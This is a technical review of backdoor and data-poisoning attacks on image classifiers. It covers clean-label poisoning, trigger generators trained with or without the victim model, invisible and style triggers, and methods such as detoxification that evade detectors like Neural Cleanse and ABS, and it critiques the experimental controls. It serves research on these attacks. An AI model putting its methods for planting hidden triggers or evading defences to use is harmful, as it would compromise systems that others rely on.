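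A later experiment in *Wicked Oddities* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) supports the explanation. It kept the BadNets patch and the correct labels and changed only the choice of images. Nguyen and colleagues used a pre-trained network to find the members of the target class that least resembled the rest, on the theory that these are hard to learn without the patch. With 5% of the class poisoned, the ASR against a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 was 90%, compared with 31% for randomly chosen images. On GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs, the best choice of images raised the ASR only from 5.7% to 10.4%, so hard images are not always enough. The baseline also varies between set-ups. With random images at 20% of the class, Nguyen and colleagues reached 78%, far above what Turner and colleagues saw for most classes.

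Faint triggers that differ from image to image do worst. *Towards Sample-specific Backdoor Attack with Clean Labels via Attribute Trigger* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested two of them on 100 classes of ImageNet: WaNet, which warps the picture slightly, and ISSBA, which uses a pre-trained encoder to hide a different pattern in each image. Even with 80% of the target class poisoned, the ASR stayed between 0.9% and 2.2%. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to competition from the real features of the class and to the variation itself. At a poison rate of 1%, a fixed version of either trigger beat the varying one by more than 30 percentage points. A generator that gives every image its own trigger may therefore evade defences better but make the backdoor harder for the victim model to learn.

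*Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (Kirci and Gursoy, 2025) describes the same difficulty with text as with images.

### Making the picture harder to learn

Turner and colleagues left the trigger unchanged and tried two methods of altering the underlying image so that the network would have to rely on the trigger.

The GAN method first finds an encoding for an existing image $x$, meaning the vector $z$ from which the generator $G$ best reproduces it. To find it, they ran 1,000 gradient steps on

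$$E_G(x) = \arg\min_z \|x - G(z)\|_2$$

They then took an image $x_1$ from the target class and an image $x_2$ from another class, and generated an image from a mixture of the two encodings:

$$x = G\big((1-\tau)\, E_G(x_1) + \tau\, E_G(x_2)\big)$$

At $\tau = 0$ this gives a reconstruction of $x_1$, and as $\tau$ grows the image moves closer to $x_2$. The printed formula swaps the two weights, but the figures and experiments follow the version here. They then added the patch to the image and kept the label of $x_1$. To get better images, they trained each GAN on only the two classes involved, though a single GAN gave similar results. No image classifier influenced the GAN.

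The other method uses adversarial perturbation, computed on a frozen surrogate $f$. For each image $x$ with label $y$, the attacker looks for the nearby image that $f$ handles worst:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\max_{\|x' - x\| \le \epsilon} L(f(x'), y)$$

The attacker then adds the patch and keeps the label. The surrogate's feedback changes the image but not the trigger, which remains a hand-made square. The feedback doesn't train a generator either, because the attacker computes the perturbation separately for each image. Turner and colleagues used surrogates that had been trained on perturbed images. Large perturbations against such classifiers tend to look like features of another class.

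They tested the effect of $\tau$ on the deer class. Below 0.2 the GAN images did about as well as the plain baseline, and from 0.2 upward they did much better at a poison rate of 6% of the class. Since even the images at $\tau = 0$ are imperfect copies, this suggests that the GAN's own distortion contributed little. They used 0.2 for all ten classes because images typically stayed plausible up to that value. This setting improved on the baseline mainly at poison rates of 1.5% and 6%.

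They tested perturbations on the airplane class. With 75 poisoned images, or 1.5% of the class, the baseline had an ASR near zero. Perturbations of up to 16 or 32 out of 255 per colour value gave over 70%, as did those with a total size ($\ell_2$ norm) of up to 600 or 1,200. The largest perturbations visibly distorted the images, and the middle ones occasionally made an airplane look like something else, so the team chose a maximum $\ell_2$ norm of 300, or about 5 out of 255 per colour value if spread evenly. With this bound, 75 poisoned images gave an ASR above 50% on half the classes.

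Neither method reduced clean accuracy until the attacker poisoned every image in the target class. The network then relied on the patch alone and misclassified images from that class whenever the patch was missing.

Turner and colleagues also found that the network had learned to classify the perturbed images by the patch, as intended. During training on 300 perturbed automobile images, the loss on these images was low with the patch and stayed high without it.

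### What the comparison says about classifier information

The perturbed images were generally more effective as poison than the GAN images, especially when larger perturbations were allowed. The work is an early comparison of poison made with and without information from a classifier. Only the perturbed images used this information, but the two kinds of image also differed in other ways.

Turner and colleagues attribute the gap to how the images look. GAN interpolation smooths an image and leaves few strong features of any class, so a network can fit it with only a weak link between patch and label. At test time, however, the patch has to override a sharp picture of, for example, a ship. A perturbed image contains features that point to a wrong class, so the network learns to let the patch override them. An experiment with random noise fits this account. Adding a little noise to the poisoned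 images kept their features but made them harder to classify, and this raised the ASR, while adding a lot wiped out the features and lowered it.

If this is right, a method that doesn't use a classifier might work as well if it left sharp, misleading features in the image. The team didn't test such a method. It also didn't compare the two methods at equal amounts of change to the image, because it chose $\tau$ and $\epsilon$ separately, by how plausible the images looked.

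Two tests with weaker attackers provide a little more evidence. In one, the attacker blended the pixels of two images directly, without a GAN or a classifier, which did worse than the GAN but better than the baseline. In the other, the surrogate had a different architecture from the victim and was trained on another dataset with the same ten classes. The ASR fell but stayed well above the baseline, so the useful information was not specific to the victim. Such a surrogate still needs data from every class. In *Narcissus*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) objected that earlier clean-label attacks depended on knowledge of the whole training set, and designed one that needs examples of the target class only.

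Other teams have since re-run both methods. *HaS-Nets* (2020), a defence paper, replaced the GAN with an autoencoder and poisoned 25% of the target class. It reports an ASR of 93% on CIFAR-10 and 61% on Fashion-MNIST against an undefended network. A plain patch can already work on some classes at that poisoning rate, so these figures give little evidence of what interpolation added.

The perturbation method proved fragile. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) rebuilt it with 500 poisoned images and changed one condition at a time. The paper's success rate is the share of trials in which the victim misclassified one randomly chosen image with the patch, so it isn't directly comparable with an ASR over a whole test set.

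| Condition | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Rebuilt original: bound of 16 out of 255, patch of 3 by 3 pixels | 86% |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 80% |
| Bound of 8 out of 255 | 10% |
| Different patch of the same size | 2% |
| Normalised and augmented training images | 1% |
| Patch of 5 by 5 pixels | 97% |

Augmentation is the standard practice of training on randomly flipped and cropped copies of images. Turner and colleagues had already found that it defeats an attack with a patch in one corner, and that putting the patch in all four corners restores the attack. In their test on frogs, the four-corner patch exceeded 80% ASR when at least 6% of the class was poisoned. Schwarzschild and colleagues used one corner, so the drop to 1% partly repeats a known result. The effect of the smaller bound is also hard to interpret, because they describe the bound as applying to the image with the patch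 on it. Halving it may therefore have weakened the trigger as well as the perturbation. Still, the choice of patch mattered as much as anything the surrogate contributed.

Later work put classifier information into the trigger itself. For example, *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) combines adversarial noise with the kind of noise used to ruin a model's general accuracy.

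### DeepPoison: features of one class inside another

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *DeepPoison*, trained a generator with a discriminator and a feature extractor, which is the part of a classifier that turns an image into a list of numbers before the final decision. Here the extractor comes from the target model. The paper describes the set-up as a GAN with three players, and its loss has three terms:

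$$L = L_{\text{GAN}} + \alpha L_{\text{FE}} + \beta L_{\text{pert}}$$

$L_{\text{GAN}}$ is the usual adversarial loss, computed with the discriminator, and keeps the images realistic. $L_{\text{pert}}$ is the pixel difference between the altered image and the original, and keeps the change small. $L_{\text{FE}}$ is the distance between the features of the altered image and those of an image from a different class. The generator learns to make images that look like one class to a person but have features similar to another class's in the target model. On MNIST, Chen and colleagues added features of the digit 9 to images of 4s. On the face datasets LFW and CASIA, they added one person's features to pictures of another.

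The paper doesn't state the labels, but the poisoned images are meant to pass visual inspection, which implies that an altered 4 is still labelled 4. The victim model then learns that features of a 9 can indicate the label 4. At test time, an unmodified 9 acts as the trigger.

DeepPoison reached an attack success rate of 91.74% on the face data with 7% of the training samples poisoned. It also beat seven other attacks at equal poison rates on all four datasets tested.

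Ordinary images trigger DeepPoison, so it isn't a backdoor in the usual sense. It is closer to pGAN's attempt to have 3s classified as 5s than to BadNets. Such an attack can also lower clean accuracy. If an MNIST model classifies 90% of 9s as 4s, its overall accuracy drops by about nine percentage points. In face recognition, the attack could stay hidden if the triggering person is someone the system wasn't trained to recognize, as the paper's introductory example suggests. Chen and colleagues define clean accuracy but give no figures for it, and they leave the poisoned model's usability to future work.

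The ASR was also higher when the two classes were more similar, which the team measured by comparing compact fingerprints of the images. One explanation is that similar classes need less alteration, and the generator did converge faster on them. But a classifier trained on clean data also confuses similar classes more often, which could also raise the ASR, and the paper reports no clean-model control to separate the two effects.

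The statistical test in the paper doesn't support its conclusion. Chen and colleagues tested the hypothesis that DeepPoison is worse than a rival attack, and took a p-value above 0.05 as proof that the hypothesis is false. Such a value only means that the data are compatible with the hypothesis. Seven of their eight comparisons gave values between 0.06 and 0.57, so they don't establish a difference in either direction. The eighth, against an attack called Hidden Trigger without a defence, gave 0.03, and Chen and colleagues treat it as the exception.

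DeepPoison is weak evidence about feedback for another reason. The attacker uses the target's own feature extractor, which the victim's training apparently keeps fixed, so this is close to full access. But the paper includes no run without the feature term and none with a different model's extractor. Competing attacks differ from DeepPoison in too many ways to show how much the feedback contributes.

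### Invisible Poison: a trigger disguised as noise

Ning, Li and colleagues, in *Invisible Poison*, published in 2021, kept the picture intact and strengthened the trigger. They started from a visible trigger image $x$ and trained an autoencoder $E$ to turn it into something that looks like noise but produces the same features in a classifier. The features $\varphi$ come from the first five layers of a ResNet-18 that had already been trained on other images, and the loss is

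$$L = \big|\,\mu\, \varphi(E(x)) - \varphi(x)\,\big|_1 \quad \text{with} \quad \mu = 0.35$$

Because $\mu$ shrinks the features of the noise before the comparison, the autoencoder has to make them almost three times as strong as the original's. Pixel values can't exceed 255, so it spreads the extra strength over the whole image, and the pattern is no longer visible. When the team converted ordinary ImageNet pictures, a ResNet-18 that recalculated its normalisation for each batch still classified 67.76% of them correctly, compared with 69.76% of the originals.

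The attacker poisons a training image by blending it in equal parts with the noise and leaving its label unchanged. Ning and colleagues say the result looks almost identical to the original, but they showed only examples and did not test this with viewers.

They tested the attack on ten ImageNet classes with 500 training images each. With 25 poisoned images, which is 0.5% of the training set or 5% of the target class, the attack success rate was 94.3%. With 50 images it was 97.2%, and clean accuracy fell by 0.1 percentage points. They repeated the test ten times with randomly chosen target classes. There was no clean-model control, but the high rates probably come from the planted backdoor, because the same noise can't push a clean model toward every class at once.

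Ning and colleagues used a GAN only for physical attacks, in which a camera photographs a printed or displayed trigger. The noise didn't survive being photographed, and the ASR fell below 9%. The original visible trigger also failed. They therefore trained a generator, using simulated cropping and compression, to turn the original trigger into a more robust pattern. The discriminator, another ResNet-18, was trained to distinguish images with the new pattern from images with the noise. The generator received feedback only from this discriminator, not from a backdoored model. When the pattern covered the whole image, the ASR in physical tests was between 90% and 98.5%.

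The paper describes its attacker as having "zero-knowledge" of the victim. The attacker doesn't know the victim's architecture or weights, but still needs a pre-trained network whose early layers respond to images much as the victim's do. This is a mild assumption for photographs, because early layers mostly detect edges and simple shapes. In the transfer test, with 2% of the training set poisoned, noise made with ResNet-18 gave an ASR above 98% on five other architectures. The attacker must also get the poisoned images into the target class.

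Ning and colleagues compared their attack with others on a VGG-16 network trained with data augmentation. The columns give the attack success rate (ASR) on 224-by-224-pixel images when different shares of the whole training set are poisoned.

| Attack | Trigger | 2% | 1% | 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible Poison | Noise over the whole image | 98.1% | 97.2% | 91.1% |
| Turner and colleagues, perturbation method | Patch of 44 by 44 pixels | 70.9% | 37.3% | 10.2% |
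| Fixed random noise | Noise over the whole image, at a strength of 0.2 | 29.6% | 10.1% | 4.2% |

Invisible Poison's trigger covers 25 times the area of the patch, so the first two rows aren't a fair comparison of the methods. According to the text, augmentation also sharply weakened the attack by Turner and colleagues, but at 2% the ASR fell only from 73.4% to 70.9%. Random noise, the closest thing to a trigger made without a classifier, did far worse. This suggests that the pre-trained layers helped, though the noise was also weaker than the half-and-half blend.

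All three teams kept the guiding classifier fixed while they made the poison. COMBAT later trained a generator against a surrogate that was learning from the poisoned images at the same time. *Checkerboard* (2026) uses no surrogate. It calculates its trigger from a formula, keeps the images' correct labels, and outperforms earlier clean-label attacks that also limit how much each image may change.

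## Trigger generators tested with and without the victim, 2020

The clean-label experiments could not isolate the effect of a classifier's feedback, because the attacks that used it differed from the others in several ways at once. Salem and colleagues came closer in 2020. Their triggers are all small square patches that can appear in more than one place. They filled the patches with random values, the output of a generator trained alongside the victim or, in a 2022 version of the paper, the output of a generator trained alongside a different classifier.

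### Random Backdoor, BaN and c-BaN

All the attacks paste a trigger over part of an image and give the result the target label, so they are dirty-label attacks. If $p$ is the patch and $m$ is a mask that equals 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, the triggered image is

$$\tilde{x} = m \odot p + (1 - m) \odot x$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The original pixels under the patch disappear.

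Random Backdoor draws every pixel of the patch from a uniform distribution and picks its location at random from a permitted set, which had four locations in the experiments. The attacker draws a new patch for each image, so the victim can't succeed by memorising one pattern. The victim presumably learns what the patches have in common, which is a block of unrelated pixel values in one of a few places, something ordinary images rarely contain.

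The team also planted backdoors for every class at once, so that the attacker could choose the label at test time. Because a random pattern can't indicate which label the attacker wants, they used the patch's location instead. They divided the image into one region per label and let the patch move vertically within its region.

The Backdoor Generating Network (BaN) replaces the random draw with a small neural network. It takes a vector of random noise, passes it through layers of 64, 128 and 128 units, and outputs the values of the patch. It never receives the image that the patch will cover, so the pattern can't adapt to it. When there are several target labels, BaN still distinguishes them by the patch's location.

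The conditional version, c-BaN, takes the target label as a second input. Separate layers encode the noise and the label as vectors of equal size, which the network joins and turns into a patch. The pattern now determines the target label, so a trigger for any class, such as "ship" or "frog", can go in any permitted location.

### One round of joint training

BaN and the victim start training together. Let $f_\theta$ be the victim, $g_\xi$ the generator and $t$ the target label. A round goes as follows:

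1. Run a batch of clean images through the victim and compute the loss on their true labels, $\varphi_c$.
2. Draw as many noise vectors as there are images in the batch, and let the generator turn each into a patch.
3. Paste the patches onto clean images at random permitted locations.
4. Run these images through the victim and compute the loss on the target label, $\varphi_{bd}$.
5. Update the victim with both losses and the generator with the second one only:

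$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla_\theta (\varphi_c + \varphi_{bd}), \qquad \xi \leftarrow \xi - \eta_g \nabla_\xi\, \varphi_{bd}$$

Leaving out $\varphi_c$ doesn't change the generator's update, because clean images contain no patch, so their loss doesn't depend on $\xi$ at that step. The update ignores how the patches affect the victim's later weights, which is the computationally demanding part of the two-level problem. Some of that effect still reaches the generator, because its next gradient comes from a victim that has already trained on its patches.

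As written, the procedure uses as many triggered images as clean ones. For several labels, the attacker repeats steps 2 to 4 for each label and adds up the losses, so with ten labels each update combines the losses from ten triggered batches and one clean batch. Someone who could only slip images into another person's dataset could rarely get the proportion of triggered images that high.

The loss $\varphi_{bd}$ does not reward variety, and on MNIST the generator's patches looked almost the same, which resembles mode collapse in a GAN. Salem and colleagues fixed this by adding a dropout layer, which randomly switches off some values, after the generator's last layer. The patches then looked clearly different from one another, and the attack worked as well as before. So on MNIST, the variety that gives these "dynamic" triggers their name came from the dropout, since the victim's feedback alone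 had led to a nearly fixed patch.

### Equal success with and without feedback

The experiments used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. For CelebA, the team combined three yes-or-no attributes (heavy makeup, smiling, mouth slightly open) into eight classes. They trained small convolutional networks from scratch for MNIST and CelebA, and started from a pre-trained VGG-19 for CIFAR-10.

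With a single target label, Random Backdoor and BaN both reached an attack success rate of 100% on all three datasets. With every class as a target, all three methods reached approximately 100%. Salem and colleagues computed the rate over all test images, including those already in the target class, which makes no difference when the rate is this high. Random Backdoor and the generated triggers all evaded Neural Cleanse and ABS, two defences that scan a model for backdoors.

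Clean accuracy separates the methods slightly in one case. With a single target label on CIFAR-10, Random Backdoor lost a little under two percentage points, while BaN matched the clean model's 92.4%. With all ten labels as targets, the difference disappeared:

| Dataset | Clean model | Random Backdoor | BaN | c-BaN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.4% | 92.0% | 92.1% | 92.0% |

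The standard CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so the gap between 92.0% and 92.1% is about ten images. On CelebA, the models with Random Backdoor and BaN were about two percentage points more accurate than the clean model. Salem and colleagues think the triggers acted as regularisation, keeping the network from fitting its training data too closely. Whatever the cause, a gain that large is a reason not to draw strong conclusions from the single-label result on CIFAR-10.

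### Size, transparency and amount of poison

Further tests, mostly on MNIST, show when c-BaN works less well. They included square patches from 1 to 6 pixels wide. A patch of 5 by 5 pixels, about 3% of the image, gave 100% backdoor success and 99% clean accuracy. Smaller patches were harder for the model to learn and lowered its clean accuracy.

To make the trigger more transparent, they blended it with the pixels underneath:

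$$\tilde{x} = s\,p + (1 - s)\,x \quad \text{inside the patch}$$

At $s = 0.5$ or above, attack success stayed at 100%. Below 0.5, it fell, but clean accuracy didn't change. Results on CelebA were similar. Even at half strength, an added block of pixels is usually easy to see, unlike the faint triggers that later generators produced.

c-BaN worked perfectly when 30% of the training data contained triggers, but its attack success rate declined at lower poison rates. On CIFAR-10, increasing the number of permitted patch locations from four to 16 did no harm, but allowing the patch to appear anywhere significantly reduced both attack success and clean accuracy.

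Koffas, Picek and Conti (2022), in *Dynamic Backdoors with Global Average Pooling*, argued that a poison rate of about 30% is unrealistic and looked for a way to make a trigger work in any position with less poisoned data. They poisoned 100 CIFAR-10 images (0.2%) with an 8-by-8-pixel random pattern, always in the same place, and trained networks with a layer that averages over positions. At test time the trigger succeeded at least 90% of the time in its original place, but only about a third of the time at best after they moved it. Adding much more poison barely helped, so an attacker who targets images probably has to cover each position in the training data. In their sound-recognition tests, however, a large network with such a layer responded to the trigger in every position they tried, without extra poison.

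Salem and colleagues ran all of these tests on c-BaN and none on Random Backdoor, so the two can't be compared with small patches, faint patches or low poison rates, where a better trigger could show an advantage.

### Poisoning a model the generator had never met

In the 2022 version of the paper, Salem and colleagues no longer assume that the attacker controls the victim's training. They poisoned MNIST using BaN and c-BaN generators that they had trained with a CIFAR-10 classifier. The generators produced colour patches, so they averaged the three colour values to make the patches grey. On a new classifier trained on the poisoned digits, the ASR was 100% and the clean accuracy was the same as under joint training. They could also lower the poison rate to about 10%.

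The attacker with less access needs less poisoned data, which Salem and colleagues attribute to the absence of joint training. In joint training the generator keeps changing, so the victim learns from triggers that will soon be out of date, whereas a finished generator gives it a stable target. Doan, Lao and Li (2022) met a similar problem in *Marksman Backdoor*. Constant updates to the generator made joint training converge very slowly, so they trained the victim against a fixed copy and replaced that copy only once per pass through the data.

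The two poison rates may not be strictly comparable, however. *DSA* (Wang, Li and Wong, 2026), a paper on a newer attack, leaves the jointly trained attack LIRA out of its main comparison because the usual notion of a poison rate does not apply when the trigger and model train together. A 10% poison rate means a fixed set of altered images when the attacker only supplies data, but in joint training the same share of images can carry a different trigger on every pass.

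The transfer test is also weak evidence of how useful the CIFAR-10 classifier's feedback was. That classifier was trained on colour photographs of animals and vehicles, so its gradients are very unlikely to have given the generator any information specific to handwritten digits. Averaging the colours then altered the patterns further. More likely, almost any conspicuous patch would have worked. A comparison with random patches at the same 10% poison rate would have tested this, but Salem and colleagues give no poison rate for Random Backdoor.

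Doan and colleagues ran a transfer test in which the effect of feedback was more likely to carry over to a new model. They froze a trained generator and used it to poison the same dataset for a new classifier, sometimes with a different architecture. The attack success rate was at least 99.1% on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. They suspect that training the generator approximates a search for adversarial examples, which often transfer between models that have learned the same task. If so, measuring how much of the success came from the backdoor would require testing the triggers on a clean model as a control.

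### When the control already succeeds

If random patches succeed 100% of the time, a learned patch can at best tie them. This experiment therefore could not have detected a benefit from feedback in ASR, and the tie doesn't show that feedback is useless. This problem, called a ceiling effect, affects many comparisons of backdoor attacks.

Visible triggers with wrong labels easily reach an ASR near 100%. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* tested a white square of 3 by 3 pixels on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with 8,000 training images and poison rates from 5% to 20%. The victims were logistic regression, a linear support vector machine and a random forest, none of which is a deep network. The ASR was still between 96.7% and 100%, and the attacker needed no gradients from the victims.

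One remedy is to make the task harder until the attacks separate. Wang and colleagues did this by lowering the poison rate, which they computed over the whole training set. These are their success rates on CIFAR-10 against an undefended ResNet-18:

| Attack | 5% poison | 1% | 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (fixed patch) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Blended (faint overlay) | 100% | 97.4% | 92.0% |
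| Adaptive-Blend (a later variant of Blended) | 95.4% | 92.7% | 93.6% |
| ISSBA (hidden pattern that varies by image) | 98.1% | 84.1% | 48.3% |
| BppAttack (coarser colours) | 98.3% | 12.8% | 5.1% |
| WaveAttack (optimised high-frequency detail) | 100% | 99.8% | 100% |

At a poison rate of 5%, the six attacks are within five percentage points of each other, but at 0.5% they are spread across almost 95 points. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, found the same pattern among methods for choosing which images to poison. Most of them performed alike at 10% but differed at 1%.

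The fixed patch stays at 100% throughout, so lowering the poison rate alone would not show whether feedback could improve on BadNets. A lower rate might have been enough to show this for Random Backdoor, because a patch that changes its pattern and location is harder to learn.

Restricting the trigger is another way to avoid a ceiling effect. *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (2021) tested smooth triggers, which lack the fine detail that some detectors look for. The study used a small network trained on CIFAR-10 to compute a smooth pattern, which reached an ASR of about 95% within one pass through the training data. Random patches and natural images put through a smoothing filter, without using a classifier, averaged only 75.5%. Information from the classifier appears to explain the improvement.

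### Choosing the label with the pattern

Joint training let Salem and colleagues put triggers for different labels in the same location, which they could not do with Random Backdoor. An attacker using c-BaN can pick any class without having to place the patch in that class's region.

It also allows custom losses. The attacker can add a term to $\varphi_{bd}$ that penalises triggers a particular defence would catch, if that defence can be modelled as a neural network. That network would replace the discriminator that BaN dropped. An attacker who only supplies poisoned data can still customise the generator's loss but not the victim's.

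The first of these benefits doesn't strictly need feedback. An attacker could make ten fixed patches by hand, one for each class, and train the victim on all of them. Salem and colleagues did not compare c-BaN with this, but Doan and colleagues ran such a control for Marksman, their own generator of label-specific triggers. They also tried ten different reflections and ten different ways of warping the image. On CIFAR-10, with a clean model at about 94–95% accuracy, the results were:

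| Trigger | ASR, 50% poison | Loss of clean accuracy | ASR, 10% poison | Loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches | 99.0% | 5.8 points | 48.7% | 0.7 points |
| Reflections | 98.4% | 3.0 points | 73.0% | 0.6 points |
| Warping | 99.9% | 2.0 points | 30.8% | 4.6 points |
| Marksman | 100% | 0.7 points | 100% | 0.5 points |

At 50% poison, hand-made triggers had a high attack success rate (ASR) but lowered clean accuracy. At 10% poison, their ASR dropped too. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, the patches succeeded 0.3% of the time at 10% poison and Marksman 99.9%.

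The comparison between Marksman and a patch is much better evidence for learned triggers than the tie between BaN and Random Backdoor. It doesn't isolate the effect of feedback from the victim model, though, because Marksman spreads a faint pattern over the whole image and adapts it to each picture, while a patch covers a small area and is always the same. A closer control would keep Marksman's generator and visibility limit but train the generator without any signal from the victim.

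## Invisible triggers learned together with the victim, 2020–2026

Faint triggers that change with the picture, like Marksman's, grew out of work published in 2020 and 2021. Most of the teams behind it trained a generator and the victim together, as Salem and colleagues had done with BaN. They assumed that the attacker controls the whole training run and then hands over the finished model. A visible patch already gives such an attacker an attack success rate (ASR) near 100%, so the teams wanted triggers that people overlook and defences can't reconstruct. Invisibility matters only when the attacker uses the trigger, because the recipient never sees the training data.

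### Why a faint trigger is hard to learn

Suppose the victim is linear, so that its score for the target label is $w \cdot x$, and the trigger adds a pattern $\delta$ to the image. The trigger's own contribution to the score is $w \cdot \delta$. If the victim gives a triggered image the target label with probability $p$, one training step of size $\eta$ on that image raises this contribution by

$$\eta\,(1-p)\,\big(x \cdot \delta + \|\delta\|^2\big)$$

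The term $x \cdot \delta$ depends on how the pattern lines up with the picture, and training on clean images also affects it. The term $\|\delta\|^2$ depends only on the trigger. A 3-by-3-pixel patch that changes 27 colour values by their full range has $\|\delta\|^2 = 27$. A pattern that changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 photograph by 0.005 has $\|\delta\|^2 \approx 0.077$, so by this measure the victim learns it about 350 times more slowly. Deep networks are not linear, but a weaker pattern also gives them a weaker training signal.

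A trigger is even harder to learn when its pattern changes from image to image. The linear victim's learning from one pattern $\delta$ transfers to another pattern $\delta'$ in proportion to $\delta \cdot \delta'$, which is close to zero if the two are unrelated. This is consistent with the tests by Zhu and colleagues, in which fixed triggers did better than varying ones.

A generator with feedback can exploit the victim's existing weights. If no value may change by more than $\epsilon$, the most effective pattern moves every value by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign. The effects of a random pattern of the same strength mostly cancel out, so with $n$ weights of equal size it typically shifts the score $\sqrt{n}$ times less, or 55 times less for a CIFAR-10 photograph. Feedback should therefore help most when the trigger is faint, so joint training has a clearer purpose here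 than with BaN's conspicuous patches.

### A trigger that works on one image only

In *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (2020), Nguyen and Tran used an autoencoder as the generator $g$, which turns each image into a trigger pattern. A pre-defined mask determines where the pattern goes. They wanted different images to get clearly different patterns, and each pattern to work only on its own image. Many defences look for one pattern that works on all images, which should not exist here.

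Nothing in an ordinary backdoor loss rewards variety, as BaN's nearly identical patches on MNIST had shown. Nguyen and Tran therefore added a diversity loss, computed on pairs of images:

$$L_{\text{div}} = \frac{\|x - x'\|}{\|g(x) - g(x')\|}$$

If two images are 10 units apart and their patterns are only 2 units apart, the loss is 5. If the patterns are also 10 units apart, the loss is 1. The loss grows without limit as the distance between the patterns approaches zero. Nguyen and Tran write that without this term, the generator ends up producing the same pattern for all images.

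To keep triggers from working on other images, they trained the victim in three modes. For each training image $x$ with label $y$, the procedure draws a second image $x'$ and picks a mode at random:

| Mode | Probability | What the victim sees | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 0.1 | $x$ with its own trigger | Target label |
| Cross-trigger | 0.1 | $x$ with the trigger made for $x'$ | $y$ |
| Clean | 0.8 | $x$ | $y$ |

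The training step then updates both networks to lower the sum of the classification loss and the diversity loss. In clean mode the classification loss doesn't depend on the generator, so the generator receives feedback from the victim on only about a fifth of the images. In attack mode this feedback makes a pattern more effective on the image it was generated for, and in cross-trigger mode it makes the pattern less effective on other images.

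| Measure | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 99.5% | 94.7% | 99.3% |
| ASR | 99.5% | 99.3% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy with another image's trigger | 95.3% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

Clean accuracy matched that of models without a backdoor. On CIFAR-10, another image's trigger still lowered accuracy by 6.5 percentage points, so the triggers are not fully specific to their images.

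When Nguyen and Tran left out the cross-trigger mode on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy and ASR stayed the same, but accuracy with another image's trigger fell to about 10%. This is the accuracy to expect if the victim gives nearly every image the target label, since one tenth of the test images belong to that class. The attack had become an ordinary backdoor with a reusable trigger, and Neural Cleanse detected it easily. The ablations remove parts of the loss but never freeze the generator or withhold the victim's feedback from it, so they don't show whether a generator trained on another signal would have done as well.

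In the NeurIPS reviews of *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (2020), one reviewer asked why the attacker needs a backdoor at all, since adversarial examples also tailor a pattern to each image and require no access to training. The cross-trigger test can't settle this, because a perturbation computed for one image often fails on others. Testing the triggers on a clean model would help, but the main results don't include that test. The reviewer remained unconvinced after the reply and added that the triggers were very visible. The survey *Backdoor Learning* (2020) also criticizes the first attack with a separate trigger for each image for its visible triggers, and notes that the attack requires control of the training loss.

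### A sunset style and the shortcut problem

A trigger can also be a change of style. In 2021, Cheng, Liu and colleagues made ordinary pictures look as if they had been taken at sunset (*Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification*). The change is visible, but it can pass for natural light.

Their trigger generator is a CycleGAN, which learns to translate between two collections of images without matched pairs. It has two generators, one for each direction, and two discriminators that judge whether an image belongs to its collection. Its loss, as the 2020 version of *Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack* gives it, is

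$$L = L_{\text{GAN}} + 10\, L_{\text{cycle}} + L_{\text{identity}}$$

$L_{\text{GAN}}$ is the sum of the usual adversarial losses for both directions. $L_{\text{cycle}}$ is small when an image that goes through both generators comes back unchanged, which preserves the image's content. $L_{\text{identity}}$ is small when a generator doesn't change an image that already has the desired style. Cheng and colleagues trained the CycleGAN on 250 sunset photographs and a tenth of the victim's training images. The trigger generator is therefore an actual GAN, but it was trained without feedback from the target model.

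They then trained the victim on a mixture of clean images and sunset versions with the target label. On CIFAR-10, the sunset versions made up 2% of the training set. The attack worked, but the victim had learned to respond to the purplish tint of the sunset pictures, and the tint alone was enough to produce the target label. ABS could therefore expose the backdoor by finding a simple colour filter with the same effect.

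Cheng and colleagues used the victim's internal features to remove such shortcuts, in a loop they call detoxification:

1. Run clean images and their sunset versions through the victim and compare the activity of its neurons. A neuron counts as compromised if the trigger raises its activity by a large amount, relative both to its own normal level and to the highest level in its layer.
2. Train a second network, the feature injector, to alter clean images so that they activate the compromised neurons and get the target label. Its loss also penalises changes in the other neurons and visible differences from the original. The injector is simpler than the trigger generator, so it tends to find simple features, such as the tint.
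3. Give the altered images their correct labels, add them to the training set, and retrain the victim. The tint alone no longer predicts the target label.
4. Repeat until the injector can't find another shortcut or the computing budget runs out.

Feedback in this loop trains the injector and changes what the victim learns, while the trigger stays the same. Over the rounds, fewer neurons were compromised, especially in the early layers, and fewer of those led the injector to a working shortcut.

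The tests covered nine pre-trained models, including two trained on VGG-Face, a collection of face photographs. The table shows the results after the initial poisoning, given as ranges where there were several models.

| Dataset | Models | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 91.4–92.5% | 91.6–93.0% | 97.8–98.5% |
| GTSRB | 3 | 96.3–97.3% | 96.6–96.9% | 98.9–99.9% |
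| VGG-Face, 20 people | 2 | 81.9–83.1% | 79.4–80.7% | 85.2–92.0% |
| ImageNet, 10 classes | 1 | 91.2% | 90.4% | 99.0% |

During detoxification on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, both measures fluctuated only slightly, so the feedback did not raise the ASR, which was already high. It did make the backdoor harder to detect. ABS flagged five of the nine models before the loop and none after it. This before-and-after comparison is the closest the paper comes to an ablation of feedback. The loop took 1 to 2.5 hours on a single GPU, in addition to about five hours for the CycleGAN.

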